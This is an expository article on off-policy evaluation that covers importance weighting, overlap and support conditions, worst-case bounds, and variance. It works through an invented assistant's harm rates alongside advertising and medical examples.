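# Off-policy evaluation with partial overlap: estimating a new policy's outcomes from an old policy's logs

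## Judging a new policy from an old policy's records

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods that estimate how a decision rule, or *policy*, would perform, using records of decisions made under a different policy. The *target policy* is the new one to be evaluated, and the *logging policy* (many papers say "behaviour policy") is the old one that made the recorded decisions. A news site might want to estimate how many clicks a new way of choosing headlines would bring, or a hospital how patients would fare under a new prescribing rule. In both cases, the records contain the outcome of the chosen headline or drug, but not the outcomes the alternatives would have had.

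The most direct way to evaluate a new policy is to run it and measure the outcomes. Web companies routinely do this with A/B tests, also called bucket tests, which give a random share of users the changed system and compare them with the rest. This works well, but Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of the advertising system behind Microsoft's Bing search engine, point out that engineers must build the whole modification before they can test it, that an experiment typically takes a couple of months, and that traffic limits how many can run. A bad policy also harms real users during the test, as Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) observe from their work at Yahoo! in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. At Meta, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, treat evaluation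 from logs mainly as a way to choose which few of many candidate ranking models deserve a live test.

In medicine, the objection to switching on an untested policy is less about money than about harm to patients. Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a new prescribing rule that may cause unforeseen side effects.

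### Contexts, actions and outcomes

The simplest setting, the *contextual bandit*, treats each decision as separate from every other. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, describe it as a repeated round. In each round, the decision maker observes a context x, which is all the information available before choosing. The decision maker then picks an action a from a finite set and sees the outcome y of that action, but not the outcomes of the others. In the online shop of *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020), for instance, the context is the user's demographic profile, the action is a fashion item to display, and the outcome is whether the user clicks. Most papers call the outcome a reward, so larger values are better. If the outcome is instead harm (1) or no harm (0), smaller values are better, but the mathematics is the same.

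A policy π gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts all the probability on one action. Writing π0 for the logging policy, the *propensity* of a record is π0(a|x) for the action and context in that record: the probability with which the old policy chose what it did choose. The quantity to estimate is the *policy value*, the average outcome if the policy were in charge:

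V(π) = Eₓ[ Σₐ π(a|x) · m(x, a) ]

Here m(x, a) is the expected outcome of action a in context x, the sum is over all actions, and Eₓ averages over contexts as they arrive. When the outcome is harm, the policy value is the harm rate.

Many problems involve a sequence of decisions. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, describe them in the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and reward. An episode begins in some state. The agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, and this repeats until it reaches a terminal state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of the rewards, optionally with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. Unlike in a bandit problem, actions influence which states come next, as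 when a doctor's first prescription changes the patient's condition before the second.

### Three logs of one assistant

A small example makes the quantities concrete; all its numbers are invented. A software assistant receives one kind of request, so there is only one context and x drops out of the formulas. It can refuse, answer in words, or execute a command on the user's machine. Refusing never does harm, an answer does harm once in a hundred times, and an executed command once in five. The target policy refuses half the time, answers with probability 0.4 and executes with probability 0.1. Its true harm rate is therefore

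0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.024.

Executing accounts for only a tenth of the decisions and for five sixths of the harm.

The evaluator doesn't know the harm rates and has only a log of 10,000 records from an older, more conservative policy. The log comes in three versions, which differ in how often the older policy executed.

| | Harm rate | Target policy | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
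| Refuse | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.899999 |
| Answer | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Execute | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Average harm | | 0.024 | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.0010002 |

Log A will contain about 9,000 refusals, 1,000 answers, and no executions. Log B will contain about ten executions, two of them harmful. The policy behind Log C can execute, but a log of this length has only about a 1% chance of containing at least one execution.

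If the evaluator simply averages the harm in Log A, the expected result is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is too low by a factor of 24. More data would not help, because even with ten million records the average would only settle closer to 0.001. It is a sound estimate of the *old* policy's harm rate, since it weights each action by how often the old policy took it, but the new policy will take the actions in different proportions. The averages for Logs B and C are hardly better, at 0.0012 and 0.0010002.

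Measuring how well a new system's predictions fit the old log doesn't estimate the value of the actions a new policy would take, as Malmir and colleagues remark, although advertising companies have long compared models this way. Bottou and colleagues consider a change to Bing's click-prediction model that would probably improve its predictions but would likely cause a net loss of clicks and money. The change gives the model an extra input, the predicted click rate of the top ad on the page. On pages with a strong top ad, the improved model would predict a lower click rate for the second ad, so more of these second ads would move from the prominent position above the search results to the sidebar.

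### Propensities, hidden causes and a world that stays put

Correcting the proportions only works if the old policy sometimes did what the new one would do. Log A doesn't meet this condition. But even a log in which every action is common can lead to a wrong estimate, for reasons unrelated to how often each action occurs.

The evaluator needs to know the propensities or estimate them well. Ideally, the system recorded each action's probability when it chose the action, which Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging". Otherwise the evaluator must fit a model of the old policy to its records. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, show that this can work even when the old policies involved no randomness. If a search engine always showed ad a on Monday and ad b on Tuesday, with equal traffic on both days, one may treat the log as if a coin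 had chosen between the ads. This requires the two days to be interchangeable, so it isn't sound if Tuesday was a holiday.

Small errors in a small propensity also have a large effect on the estimate, because the usual estimators divide by the propensity. If an evaluator takes the execution probability in Log B to be 0.002 when it is 0.001, the error is only 0.001, but it halves the weight of every recorded execution.

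Researchers disagree about how often real systems meet this requirement. Dudík and colleagues think that in advertising and web search the operator has substantial and possibly perfect knowledge of the past policy, though they concede that engineering constraints usually make that knowledge imperfect. Malmir and colleagues, writing a decade later about large advertising platforms, find propensities "typically neither logged nor well-defined". Auctions, filters, caches and business rules act between the ranking model and the user's screen, and the production policy itself changes over time, so no single probability describes why a given ad appeared. The two views fit different kinds of system. An assistant that draws one of three actions and records the probability is close to the favourable case, unless several components can each alter the choice after the draw.

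The second requirement is that nothing outside the recorded context influenced both the action and the outcome. Statisticians call such an influence a confounder, and Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with a 1986 comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given most of the easy cases to the less invasive procedure, and 270 of its patients had small stones, compared with 87 of the surgical patients.

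Two possible target policies are surgery for everyone and the milder procedure for everyone. We can estimate the value of each across all 700 patients, of whom 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. If stone size was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choice and the recovery, the success rates above give surgery a value of about 83% and the milder procedure about 78%, almost exactly the raw figures swapped. The correction is easy because the records include stone size. If the doctors had judged it by eye and not written it down, the worse treatment would have looked better in the same 700 outcomes, and no reweighting of the remaining columns would have revealed the mistake.

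Often the confounder is something nobody could have recorded. In three hours of Bing traffic, the second ad on a page was clicked 7.5% of the time when the top ad had a high predicted click rate and 6.2% when it was low. The comparison reversed when Bottou and colleagues split the pages by whether the second ad's own predicted click rate was low or high. The likely common cause is the user's intention, since people who want to buy something click on ads in every position. The second ad's prediction only partly reflects that intention, and the researchers do not trust even the corrected comparison.

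Randomisation prevents hidden causes from influencing the choice of action, provided that the logging policy's probabilities depended only on the recorded context and that the action drawn was the one taken. Wang's lecture slides, *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, give ad-hoc promotions and human operators overruling the system as typical ways in which hidden causes affect the choice. In the example, suppose that operators had let the assistant execute commands only on machines with nothing of value on them. The ten executions in Log B might then show no harm, and an evaluator who made no arithmetic errors would still conclude that executing is safe.

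Finally, the environment must stay as it was. Taufiq and colleagues put the assumption compactly by writing the probability of a record as a product of three factors:

p(x) · π0(a|x) · p(y|x, a)

The first factor is the probability of the context, the second is the probability that the policy chooses the action in that context, and the third is the probability of the outcome given the context and action. Replacing the old policy with the new one changes the second factor from π0 to π and is assumed to leave the other two unchanged.

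People may change their behavior when they notice a new policy. Bottou and colleagues note that too many irrelevant ads train users to ignore ads or drive them to a competing site. Advertisers also revise their bids when the auction changes. Once users of the invented assistant learn that it executes commands, they might bring it jobs they used to do by hand, and the harm rate of 0.20 would then describe a kind of work it no longer gets. A log from before the change doesn't record these reactions. A live test captures some of them, but Bottou and colleagues doubt that a live test in advertising can control for users and advertisers at the same time.

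### From survey weights to recommender systems

The central idea comes from survey sampling. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, considered surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator weights each response by the inverse of its selection probability, so a household with a one-in-fifty chance of entering the sample counts as fifty households. In off-policy evaluation, the logging policy acts as the sampling scheme because it selects which action's outcome enters the records, and the propensity is the selection probability.

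James Robins and others brought the weights into causal inference, using them to estimate the effects of treatments from observational records, where nobody had designed the selection. Newman (2006), in *Causal analysis of case-control data*, explains that the approach resembles survey weighting, except that the analyst must estimate the weights from the study's own data, whereas a survey's designer fixes them beforehand. Wang shows that the average effect of a treatment is itself a policy value. Suppose a policy tosses a fair coin to decide whether to treat each patient. If a treated patient is scored at twice the outcome and an untreated one at minus twice the outcome, the average score equals the treatment's average effect.

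Precup and colleagues brought weighting into reinforcement learning in 2000, using its name from simulation, importance sampling. They saw the difficulty as a mismatch between the distribution of data the target policy would produce and that of the data available from another policy. They were partly interested in using data efficiently, since an agent can follow only one policy at a time but could learn about many from the same experience.

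Recommender and advertising systems then supplied far larger logs than surveys and clinics had, and sometimes let researchers check their estimates. Li and colleagues used a log from the front page of Yahoo!, where the site had picked articles uniformly at random. They ran each candidate algorithm through the log and kept only the visits where it chose the article the site had shown, about one visit in K when there are K articles. The click rate on these visits agreed well with live tests of the same algorithms. That result depended on a logging policy that gave every article an equal chance, which few operators will accept.

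Current work is largely about less informative logs. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori and Ushiku (2026) name personalised medicine, education, advertising and content recommendation as fields where evaluators commonly face very few records, deterministic logging policies or new actions. A new action has no records at all, as with Log A and an assistant that starts to execute commands.

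## Shared support and what cannot be known without it

The policy behind Log A could never have executed a command, and the target policy executes one time in ten. This breaks the condition that most off-policy methods start from. A logging policy π0 and a target policy π have *shared support* when

π0(a|x) > 0 for every context x and action a with π(a|x) > 0.

In each context, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) call this "full support" in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*; statisticians often call it "positivity" or "common support".

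The condition applies in only one direction. The logging policy may take any number of actions that the target policy never takes, and the evaluator has no use for those records. Suppose the assistant had been running the new policy, and someone wanted to know the harm rate of the old, conservative one. The evaluator could ignore the roughly 1,000 executions in the log and use the thousands of refusals and answers, the only actions the old policy takes. The direction is easy to get backwards. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) states it in reverse in its introduction, although its mathematics is correct.

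Studies of medical treatments usually require a stronger condition, 0 < e(x) < 1, where e(x) is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. Both bounds are needed because the average treatment effect compares two target policies: treating everyone, which requires e(x) > 0, and treating no one, which requires e(x) < 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* that an analyst who wants just the effect on the patients who were treated needs only e(x) < 1. The records already contain those patients' outcomes under treatment, so they only need to have had some chance of going untreated.

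### Support, strict overlap, weak overlap and the log at hand

Shared support only requires that the old policy give nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take. A log's usefulness also depends on the importance weights π(a|x)/π0(a|x), by which an evaluator scales the recorded outcomes. *Strict overlap* requires that no weight exceed some fixed constant. For treatments, the condition on the propensity e(x) is η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η for some fixed η above zero, so no weight exceeds 1/η. This version also appears in the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). D'Amour and colleagues explain that the error guarantees of many modern estimators require strict overlap because the propensity is in the denominator of the smallest variance these estimators can achieve.

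*Weak overlap* lets the weights grow without limit but restricts how often large ones occur. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, require constants δ > 0 and C such that, for every t > 0,

P(w^(1+δ) ≥ t) ≤ C/t,

where the probability is under the logging policy. Their setting is a long sequence of decisions. There w compares how often the two policies visit a state, and they still assume that the ratio of action probabilities is bounded.

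They give the example of a queue with a single server, where the new policy brings in more customers. Suppose the server is busy 50% of the time under the old policy and 60% under the new one. The standard formula for such a queue makes the weight 0.8 × 1.2ⁿ when n customers are present, which is about 5 for ten customers and more than 7,000 for fifty. The weight has no upper limit, so strict overlap fails. But long queues are so rare under the old policy that the average squared weight is only 1.14. If the new policy kept the server busy 80% of the time, the weight would be 0.4 × 1.6ⁿ and the average squared weight would be infinite. Mehrabi and Wager study an estimator that caps the largest weights. If the average squared weight is finite, the estimator's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the record's length, as it would under strict overlap. The estimator still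 approaches the right answer when the average is infinite, but more slowly.

The assistant has one context and three actions, so there are only three weights and shared support guarantees strict overlap. That guarantee helps little with Log C, where an execution has a weight of 0.1/0.000001 = 100,000 and the log has 10,000 records. In practice, evaluation requires overlap in the finite sample, meaning that the log contains enough records of what the target policy does.

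| | Log A | Log B | Log C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared support | no | yes | yes |
| Weight of an execution | undefined | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected executions in 10,000 records | 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the log contains none | 100% | under 0.01% | 99% |

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, call a probability of exactly zero a structural violation and a tiny probability a practical one. Log C has a practical violation. An evaluator with exact propensities could tell it from Log A, because the recorded probabilities of refusing and answering add up to 0.999999 instead of 1, but would still know nothing about how much harm an execution does. More data would eventually help with Log C, but not with Log A. Ten million records from the policy behind Log C would contain about ten executions, as many as Log B has in ten thousand.

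For structural gaps there is a simple measure, the *unsupported mass*, which Sachdeva and colleagues call the "support divergence":

Eₓ[ Σ π(a|x) ], where the sum is over the actions with π0(a|x) = 0.

The share of the target policy's decisions that the logging policy could never have made is 0.1 in Log A. It is zero in Logs B and C, so it does not detect thin overlap there. The evaluator can compute this share before looking at any outcomes because it depends only on the two policies and the contexts. If both policies are deterministic, it is the share of contexts in which they disagree.

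### Two worlds that produce the same log

A short argument shows that an unsupported action differs in kind from a rare one, and that a better estimator can't solve the problem. Suppose two worlds differ only in the harm rate of an execution, so that executions never do harm in one world and always do in the other. The argument has four premises.

1. Nothing the evaluator knows excludes either world.
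2. The probability of a log is the product of its records' probabilities, and the harm rate of executing enters this product only through records of executions.
3. The old policy never executes. A log that contains an execution therefore has probability zero in both worlds, and any other log has the same probability in both.
4. An estimator is a calculation from the log, possibly with some random numbers of its own.

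Any estimator therefore gives each possible answer with the same probability in both worlds, but the target policy's harm rate is 0.004 in one and 0.104 in the other. The distances from any estimate to these two rates add up to at least 0.1, so the estimator's average error is 0.05 or more in at least one of the worlds, however many records the logs contain.

A single number therefore requires giving up a premise. Using other data gives up the fourth. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, do this by trying actions on the live system when the log has too little data on them, and using the log for the rest. An outcome model that returns a prediction for executions gives up the first premise, because the form of the model excludes most of the worlds the log allows. The prediction may be good,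 but the evidence for it has to come from outside the log. An evaluator who guessed 0.024 would be exactly right about the assistant, but nothing in Log A would support that guess over 0.09.

The argument applies within each context, so it isn't enough for every action to be common overall. Langford, Strehl and Wortman prove this in *Exploration Scavenging* (2008) with two kinds of input, 0 and 1, that arrive equally often. The old policy takes action 0 on input 0 and action 1 on input 1, and the target policy does the opposite. In one world, only action 1 on input 1 earns a reward. In the other, every combination earns a reward except action 0 on input 0. Both worlds produce the same log, in which input 0 always earns 0 and input 1 always earns 1. Each action appears in half the records, but the target policy's value is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. The target policy's unsupported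 mass is 1, so the log contains no information about its value.

Missing support also causes problems when someone uses the estimates to choose among policies. Estimators that only reweight logged outcomes in effect score an unsupported action as zero. Sachdeva and colleagues consider rewards between −1 and 0, with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's decisions are unsupported and would each earn −1, the estimate includes only the remaining −0.1 of its value, and the two policies look equally good however long the log is. When the outcome is harm, zero is also the best possible score, so these estimators treat actions that the old policy never took as perfectly safe.

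### The worst-case interval

The log still settles part of the answer. Khan and colleagues split the policy value into the contribution of supported actions, which the data determine, and that of unsupported ones, which they don't. For Log A, the split is

V(π) = (0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.01) + 0.1 × h = 0.004 + 0.1h,

where h is the unknown harm rate of executing. Since h is a rate, it lies between 0 and 1, and the target policy's harm rate lies between 0.004 and 0.104. In general, if outcomes lie between ℓ and u, the interval has width

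unsupported mass × (u − ℓ).

This kind of reasoning is called partial identification. Intervals that use only the range of the outcome are often called Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, the economist who published such bounds for treatment effects in 1990. Without further assumptions, any narrower interval could miss the true value, because every value within the bounds corresponds to some possible h. Khan and colleagues get narrower intervals by assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the context.

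Sampling error adds further uncertainty to the interval, which is not a confidence interval. With about 1,000 answers in the log, the estimate of 0.004 has a standard error of roughly 0.0013. Four times as many records would halve that error but leave the interval's width of 0.1 unchanged.

Even an interval this wide can answer some questions. The old policy's harm rate is 0.001, and the new policy answers four times as often, so apart from sampling error its harm rate is at least 0.003 higher, whatever the outcomes of executions. An operator who would accept any harm rate below 0.15 can also tell that the new policy is acceptable, but one whose limit is 0.05 would first need to learn something about executions. If the outcome were a sum of money with no natural limit, the interval would be unbounded.

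### Bounds for propensities that are small but not zero

Taken literally, the formula gives Log C a width of zero, since no action there is unsupported. But nearly every such log lacks executions, so a sensible evaluator would treat executing as unsupported and report 0.004 to 0.104 again. Susmann and colleagues turn this into a general method for the average treatment effect, the mean difference in outcome between treating everyone and treating no one. They assume outcomes between 0 and 1 and no hidden common causes, and choose a threshold c between 0 and ½. Writing m(x, 1) and m(x, 0) for the expected outcomes with and without treatment, the part they estimate from data is

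ψ(c) = E[ m(x, 1) · 1{e(x) > c} − m(x, 0) · 1{e(x) < 1 − c} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Where treatment is rarer than the threshold, they let the treated outcome be anything from 0 to 1, and they do the same for the untreated outcome where going without treatment is that rare. The effect then lies between ψ(c) − P(e(x) ≥ 1 − c) and ψ(c) + P(e(x) ≤ c). The width is the share of people whose propensity is within c of 0 or 1.

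A smaller threshold shrinks this group but leaves larger weights in the estimate of ψ(c), which makes it noisier. The cut-off is also sharp, so a slight error in an estimated propensity can move a person across it. Susmann and colleagues replace the cut-off with a smooth curve that always errs towards a wider interval. They then use targeted minimum loss-based estimation, which fits models of the outcome and the propensity and adjusts the fits to remove the leading error in the bounds.

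Analysts will want to try many thresholds and report the narrowest interval, but an interval chosen this way would normally be too narrow. To prevent this, the method simulates the sampling error at all the thresholds jointly by multiplying each record's contribution by random numbers (a "multiplier bootstrap"). It then widens every interval to allow for the worst case among the thresholds. In the researchers' experience, this makes the intervals about 10% wider, as the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors rises to about 2.1.

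Their first simulation gave a tenth of the subjects a propensity below 2% or above 98%, with a true effect of about 0.227. They compared the bounds' confidence interval with that of a standard doubly robust estimator, which corrects an outcome model's predictions using weighted data. In samples of 1,000, the bounds' interval averaged 0.19 wide and always excluded zero, while the standard interval averaged 0.90 wide and excluded zero 57% of the time. But in samples of 100, the standard method detected the effect more often, in 51% of samples against 34% for the bounds.

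The bounds' advantage in average width comes from samples that happen to contain a subject with an enormous weight. At 1,000 subjects, the median widths were almost equal, at 0.20 for the bounds and 0.19 for the standard method. Samples with an enormous weight become more common as sample size grows, which is why the standard interval's average width rose from 0.52 at 100 subjects to 0.90 at 1,000. Among samples of 1,000 selected to contain a weight above 100, the average width was 0.17 for the bounds and 1.35 for the standard method. The bounds are also cautious, as their nominal 95% intervals contained the truth in 98% to 99% of the unselected samples. The simulation had severe overlap violations by design, and both methods were given correctly specified models. In a second simulation, which used random forests instead, the standard interval again failed to narrow with more data when very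 small propensities were common.

They also reanalysed the records of 5,735 hospital patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter placed in the right side of the heart within a day of admission. The standard interval for the effect on 30-day survival ran from −1 to 1, the entire possible range. The bounds ran from −0.10 to −0.03, meaning that the catheter lowered survival by 3 to 10 percentage points, provided that the 72 recorded patient characteristics captured every common cause of treatment and survival. The bounds are this narrow because very few patients had extreme propensities. If a tenth of the patients had had propensities beyond the threshold, the interval would have been at least 0.1 wide, and an effect of a few percentage points could not have been distinguished from zero.

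### Why logs lack actions

The size of the unsupported group depends on why the old system left actions out. The most common reason is that the system was deterministic. A search engine that always shows the ad with the highest score never logs what the second-best ad would have earned on the same page. Some deterministic systems still produce usable logs, as the search engine that alternated two ads by day did. Langford and colleagues show that a log from several deterministic policies, used in such a rotation, can be used to evaluate any new policy that picks among them case by case.

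Other actions are missing because someone prohibited them. The surest way to get shared support with every possible target policy is to choose all actions with equal probability, but Khan and colleagues note that this can be unethical or too expensive in high-stakes settings. People forbid an action because they expect it to do harm, so the missing outcomes are likely to be worse than the recorded ones, and the upper half of the worst-case interval deserves more attention than it would if actions were missing at random. Some actions are missing because they didn't exist when the log was made, and the evaluator has no outcomes for those either.

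When a policy chooses from a large set of actions, some can lack support even though no one decided to exclude them. Sachdeva and colleagues observe that in a recommender system with a large catalogue, only a small percentage of the items may have any chance of being shown. The problem is worse when each action is a combination of items. An advertiser that fills four positions from fifty ads has about 5.5 million possible pages, and Langford and colleagues point out that with many ads and long pages, the exact page a new policy would choose is unlikely to appear often in the log.

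One response is to restrict the target policy to supported actions and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. For Log A, the restricted policy refuses with probability 5/9, answers with probability 4/9 and has a harm rate of about 0.0044. That figure is correct for an assistant that never executes commands, but the assistant proposed for release sometimes does.

### Contexts with many variables

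Overlap can also disappear because the evaluator knows a great deal about each case. D'Amour and colleagues show that strict overlap becomes more restrictive as the number p of context variables grows. If η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η, no classifier can distinguish treated from untreated subjects with accuracy above 1 − η. But if the variables are roughly independent and each differs a little between the two groups, a classifier that combines enough of them will be right almost every time. Strict overlap can therefore hold as p grows only if the average difference per variable shrinks.

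For a population in which half the subjects receive treatment, their result is

average difference in means ≤ √(λ/p) · √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix within a group and is large when the variables are strongly correlated. Take η = 0.1 and independent variables with a standard deviation of 1, so that λ = 1. With 100 variables, the two groups' means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average; with 10,000 variables, by at most 0.027. Few groups formed by doctors' or customers' choices are that similar.

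The argument assumes that η stays fixed as variables are added and that λ grows more slowly than p. If a few underlying factors drive most of the variation, the variables are largely redundant and the bound stops tightening. Strict overlap is also plausible in many dimensions when the treatment depends on only a few variables or on a simple hidden class, but the analyst must then believe that those variables or that class also capture all the confounding. Randomisation by the operator guarantees strict overlap. For example, a system that makes a random fifth of its two-way choices by fair coin toss has η = 0.1 however many variables describe the context. The result therefore matters mainly for logs from systems that nobody randomised.

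Discarding subjects with extreme propensities may leave very few. If the best classifier predicts treatment correctly 99% of the time, D'Amour and colleagues' bound implies that at most 10% of the population can have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Missing support and hidden causes

Analysts add variables to guard against hidden causes of both action and outcome. D'Amour and colleagues observe that each added variable makes it more plausible that no such cause remains hidden, but also makes the action more predictable, which reduces overlap.

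With known propensities, an evaluator can see where support is missing and measure how much is missing, and the estimate for the supported actions remains sound. A hidden cause, by contrast, can bias the estimate for every action, including the common ones, and the propensities don't reveal it. Susmann and colleagues note that without further assumptions, worst-case bounds on a treatment effect that allow for any hidden cause always include zero, whereas their bounds for missing overlap can exclude zero if the group without overlap is small enough. Randomising removes hidden causes but doesn't create support. The policy behind Log A may have drawn every logged action at random while giving other actions zero probability.

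The same fact about a system can cause either problem, depending on whether the log records it. Suppose again that operators let the assistant execute commands only on machines that hold nothing of value, where executions do no harm. Suppose also that 70% of machines hold something of value, that the target policy would execute equally often on every machine, and that its executions would still do harm one time in five on average. If the log has no column for the machine's value, an evaluator with Log B sees ten harmless executions and estimates a harm rate of about 0.004. If the log has that column, the machine's value is part of the context and the unsupported mass is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The evaluator then reports a range from 0.004 to 0.074, which contains the true rate of 0.024.

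## Importance weighting, its bias and its variance

An interval is often less than an operator wants, and the usual way to get a single number from a log is to weight its records. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) multiplies each logged outcome by its importance weight and averages the results:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/π0(aᵢ|xᵢ).

In Log B, a refusal has a weight of 0.56 and an answer 4, compared with 100 for an execution.

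To see why this works, take one context x. The old policy draws action a with probability π0(a|x), so the average of the weighted outcome is

Σ π0(a|x) · [π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] · m(x, a) = Σ π(a|x) · m(x, a),

where both sums are over the actions with π0(a|x) > 0. The propensities cancel, and the right-hand side looks like the target policy's expected outcome in that context. But the sum covers only actions the old policy could take. The derivation needs shared support at exactly this point, to extend the sum to everything the target policy does. With shared support, averaging over contexts gives V(π), so IPS is unbiased for a log of any length.

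Owen (2018) points out in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides on importance sampling, that an unsupported action does not bias the estimate if its expected outcome is zero. Refusing never does harm, so a log from an assistant that never refused could still give an unbiased estimate of the harm rate. The evaluator would have to know from a source other than the log that refusals are harmless.

### Missing actions count as zero

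Without shared support, the terms for the unsupported actions drop out. Sachdeva and colleagues give the resulting bias as

−Eₓ[ Σ π(a|x) · m(x, a) ], where the sum is over the actions with π0(a|x) = 0.

The bias of IPS is minus the target policy's expected outcome on unsupported actions. For Log A, the bias is −0.1 × 0.20 = −0.02, so IPS converges to 0.004 when the true harm rate is 0.024.

Now suppose the evaluator records safety instead of harm, with 1 for a harmless outcome and 0 for a harmful one. The target policy's true safety rate is 0.976. From Log A, IPS converges to 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.896, which implies a harm rate of 0.104. The log, the policies and the estimator are unchanged, but the estimated harm rate has gone from one sixth of the true value to more than four times the true value.

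The missing terms count as zero, which means "harmless" in one coding and "harmful" in the other, so the two codings give opposite ends of the worst-case interval. In advertising and recommendation, where the outcome is usually a click, zero is the worst possible result, so missing support makes a new policy look worse than it is. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], training with IPS produced much worse policies.

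### The variance and the squared weights

The variance of the IPS estimate is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( E₀[w²y²] − V(π)² ),

where E₀ averages over records from the logging policy and the formula assumes shared support. Owen notes a useful identity: E₀[w²y²] equals the average of wy² under the *target* policy. A weight of 100 thus matters in proportion to how often the target policy takes the action and how large the outcome then is. For harm, y² = y, and Log B gives

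0.4 × 0.01 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.016 + 2 = 2.016.

Subtracting V(π)² hardly changes this. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0142. Running the target policy for 10,000 requests would give an estimate of its harm rate with a standard error of 0.0015. Matching that precision from the old policy's logs would take about 860,000 records, 86 times as many. Nearly all of the variance comes from executions.

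An evaluator can't compute this before knowing the harm rates, but can bound it. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, E₀[w²y²] is at most E₀[w²], the mean squared weight, which depends only on the two policies. With shared support it equals

E₀[w²] = 1 + χ²(π‖π0),

where χ² is the chi-square divergence, the average squared distance of the weights from 1. *Importance Sampling* (2015) finds that the number of records needed for accurate estimates grows in proportion to this quantity. In Log B it is 11.9, nearly all of it from executions. Dividing the length of the log by 11.9 gives about 840, a figure known as the effective sample size.

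This suggests that the evaluator needs about 12 times as much data as a live test, but estimating harm takes 86 times as much. The mean squared weight does not depend on outcomes, and here the harm is concentrated in the action with the largest weight. We should expect this whenever the old policy avoided an action because it was dangerous.

The variance may exaggerate the difficulty. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general settings about e^D records are necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the weight under the target policy. For Log B, e^D is about 2. This is only a rough guide, because Owen calculates that using one of their theorems to ensure 95% confidence would take 6.55 trillion times e^D records.

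The figure is also small because of what counts as an accurate estimate. An estimate of 0.004 is within 0.02 of the true harm rate of 0.024, but it is useless to someone who wants to know that rate. For rare events, Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask that the *ratio* of the estimate to the truth be near 1, and measure the divergence from the log to the target policy's harmful records alone. This gives about 2,400 records for Log B. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a sharper condition, that the log must be long compared with the weight of a typical harmful record divided by the harm rate. Under the target policy, five out of six harmful records are executions, so for Log B this number is 100/0.024, or about 4,200. A log of 10,000 records is only about 2.4 times as long.

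### What one log is likely to show

The standard error describes the spread over many logs, but an evaluator has only one. In Log B, the expected number of harmful executions is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.20 = 2, and each adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the estimate. The table assumes that the log also contains the expected ten harmful answers. The last column shows the error an evaluator would calculate from the log.

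| Harmful executions in Log B | Chance | IPS estimate | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.004 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.014 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.024 | 0.0142 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 0.034 | 0.0174 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 0.044 or more | 0.0200 or more |

The top row, where the log contains none of the rare events, is the dangerous case. The estimate is a sixth of the true value, yet its calculated error is smaller than that of a live test. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0065, far below the true value. Beh and colleagues give the general rule for the probability of this case: if a long log contains a rare event c times on average, the chance that it contains none is about e⁻ᶜ, here e⁻².

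The estimate and its calculated error rise and fall together because both depend on the same few records. Owen warns that this correlation is typical, and that it is unsafe to combine importance-sampling estimates by giving more weight to those with smaller calculated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis find "an inherent unreliability" in using the calculated variance to judge whether an estimate has converged.

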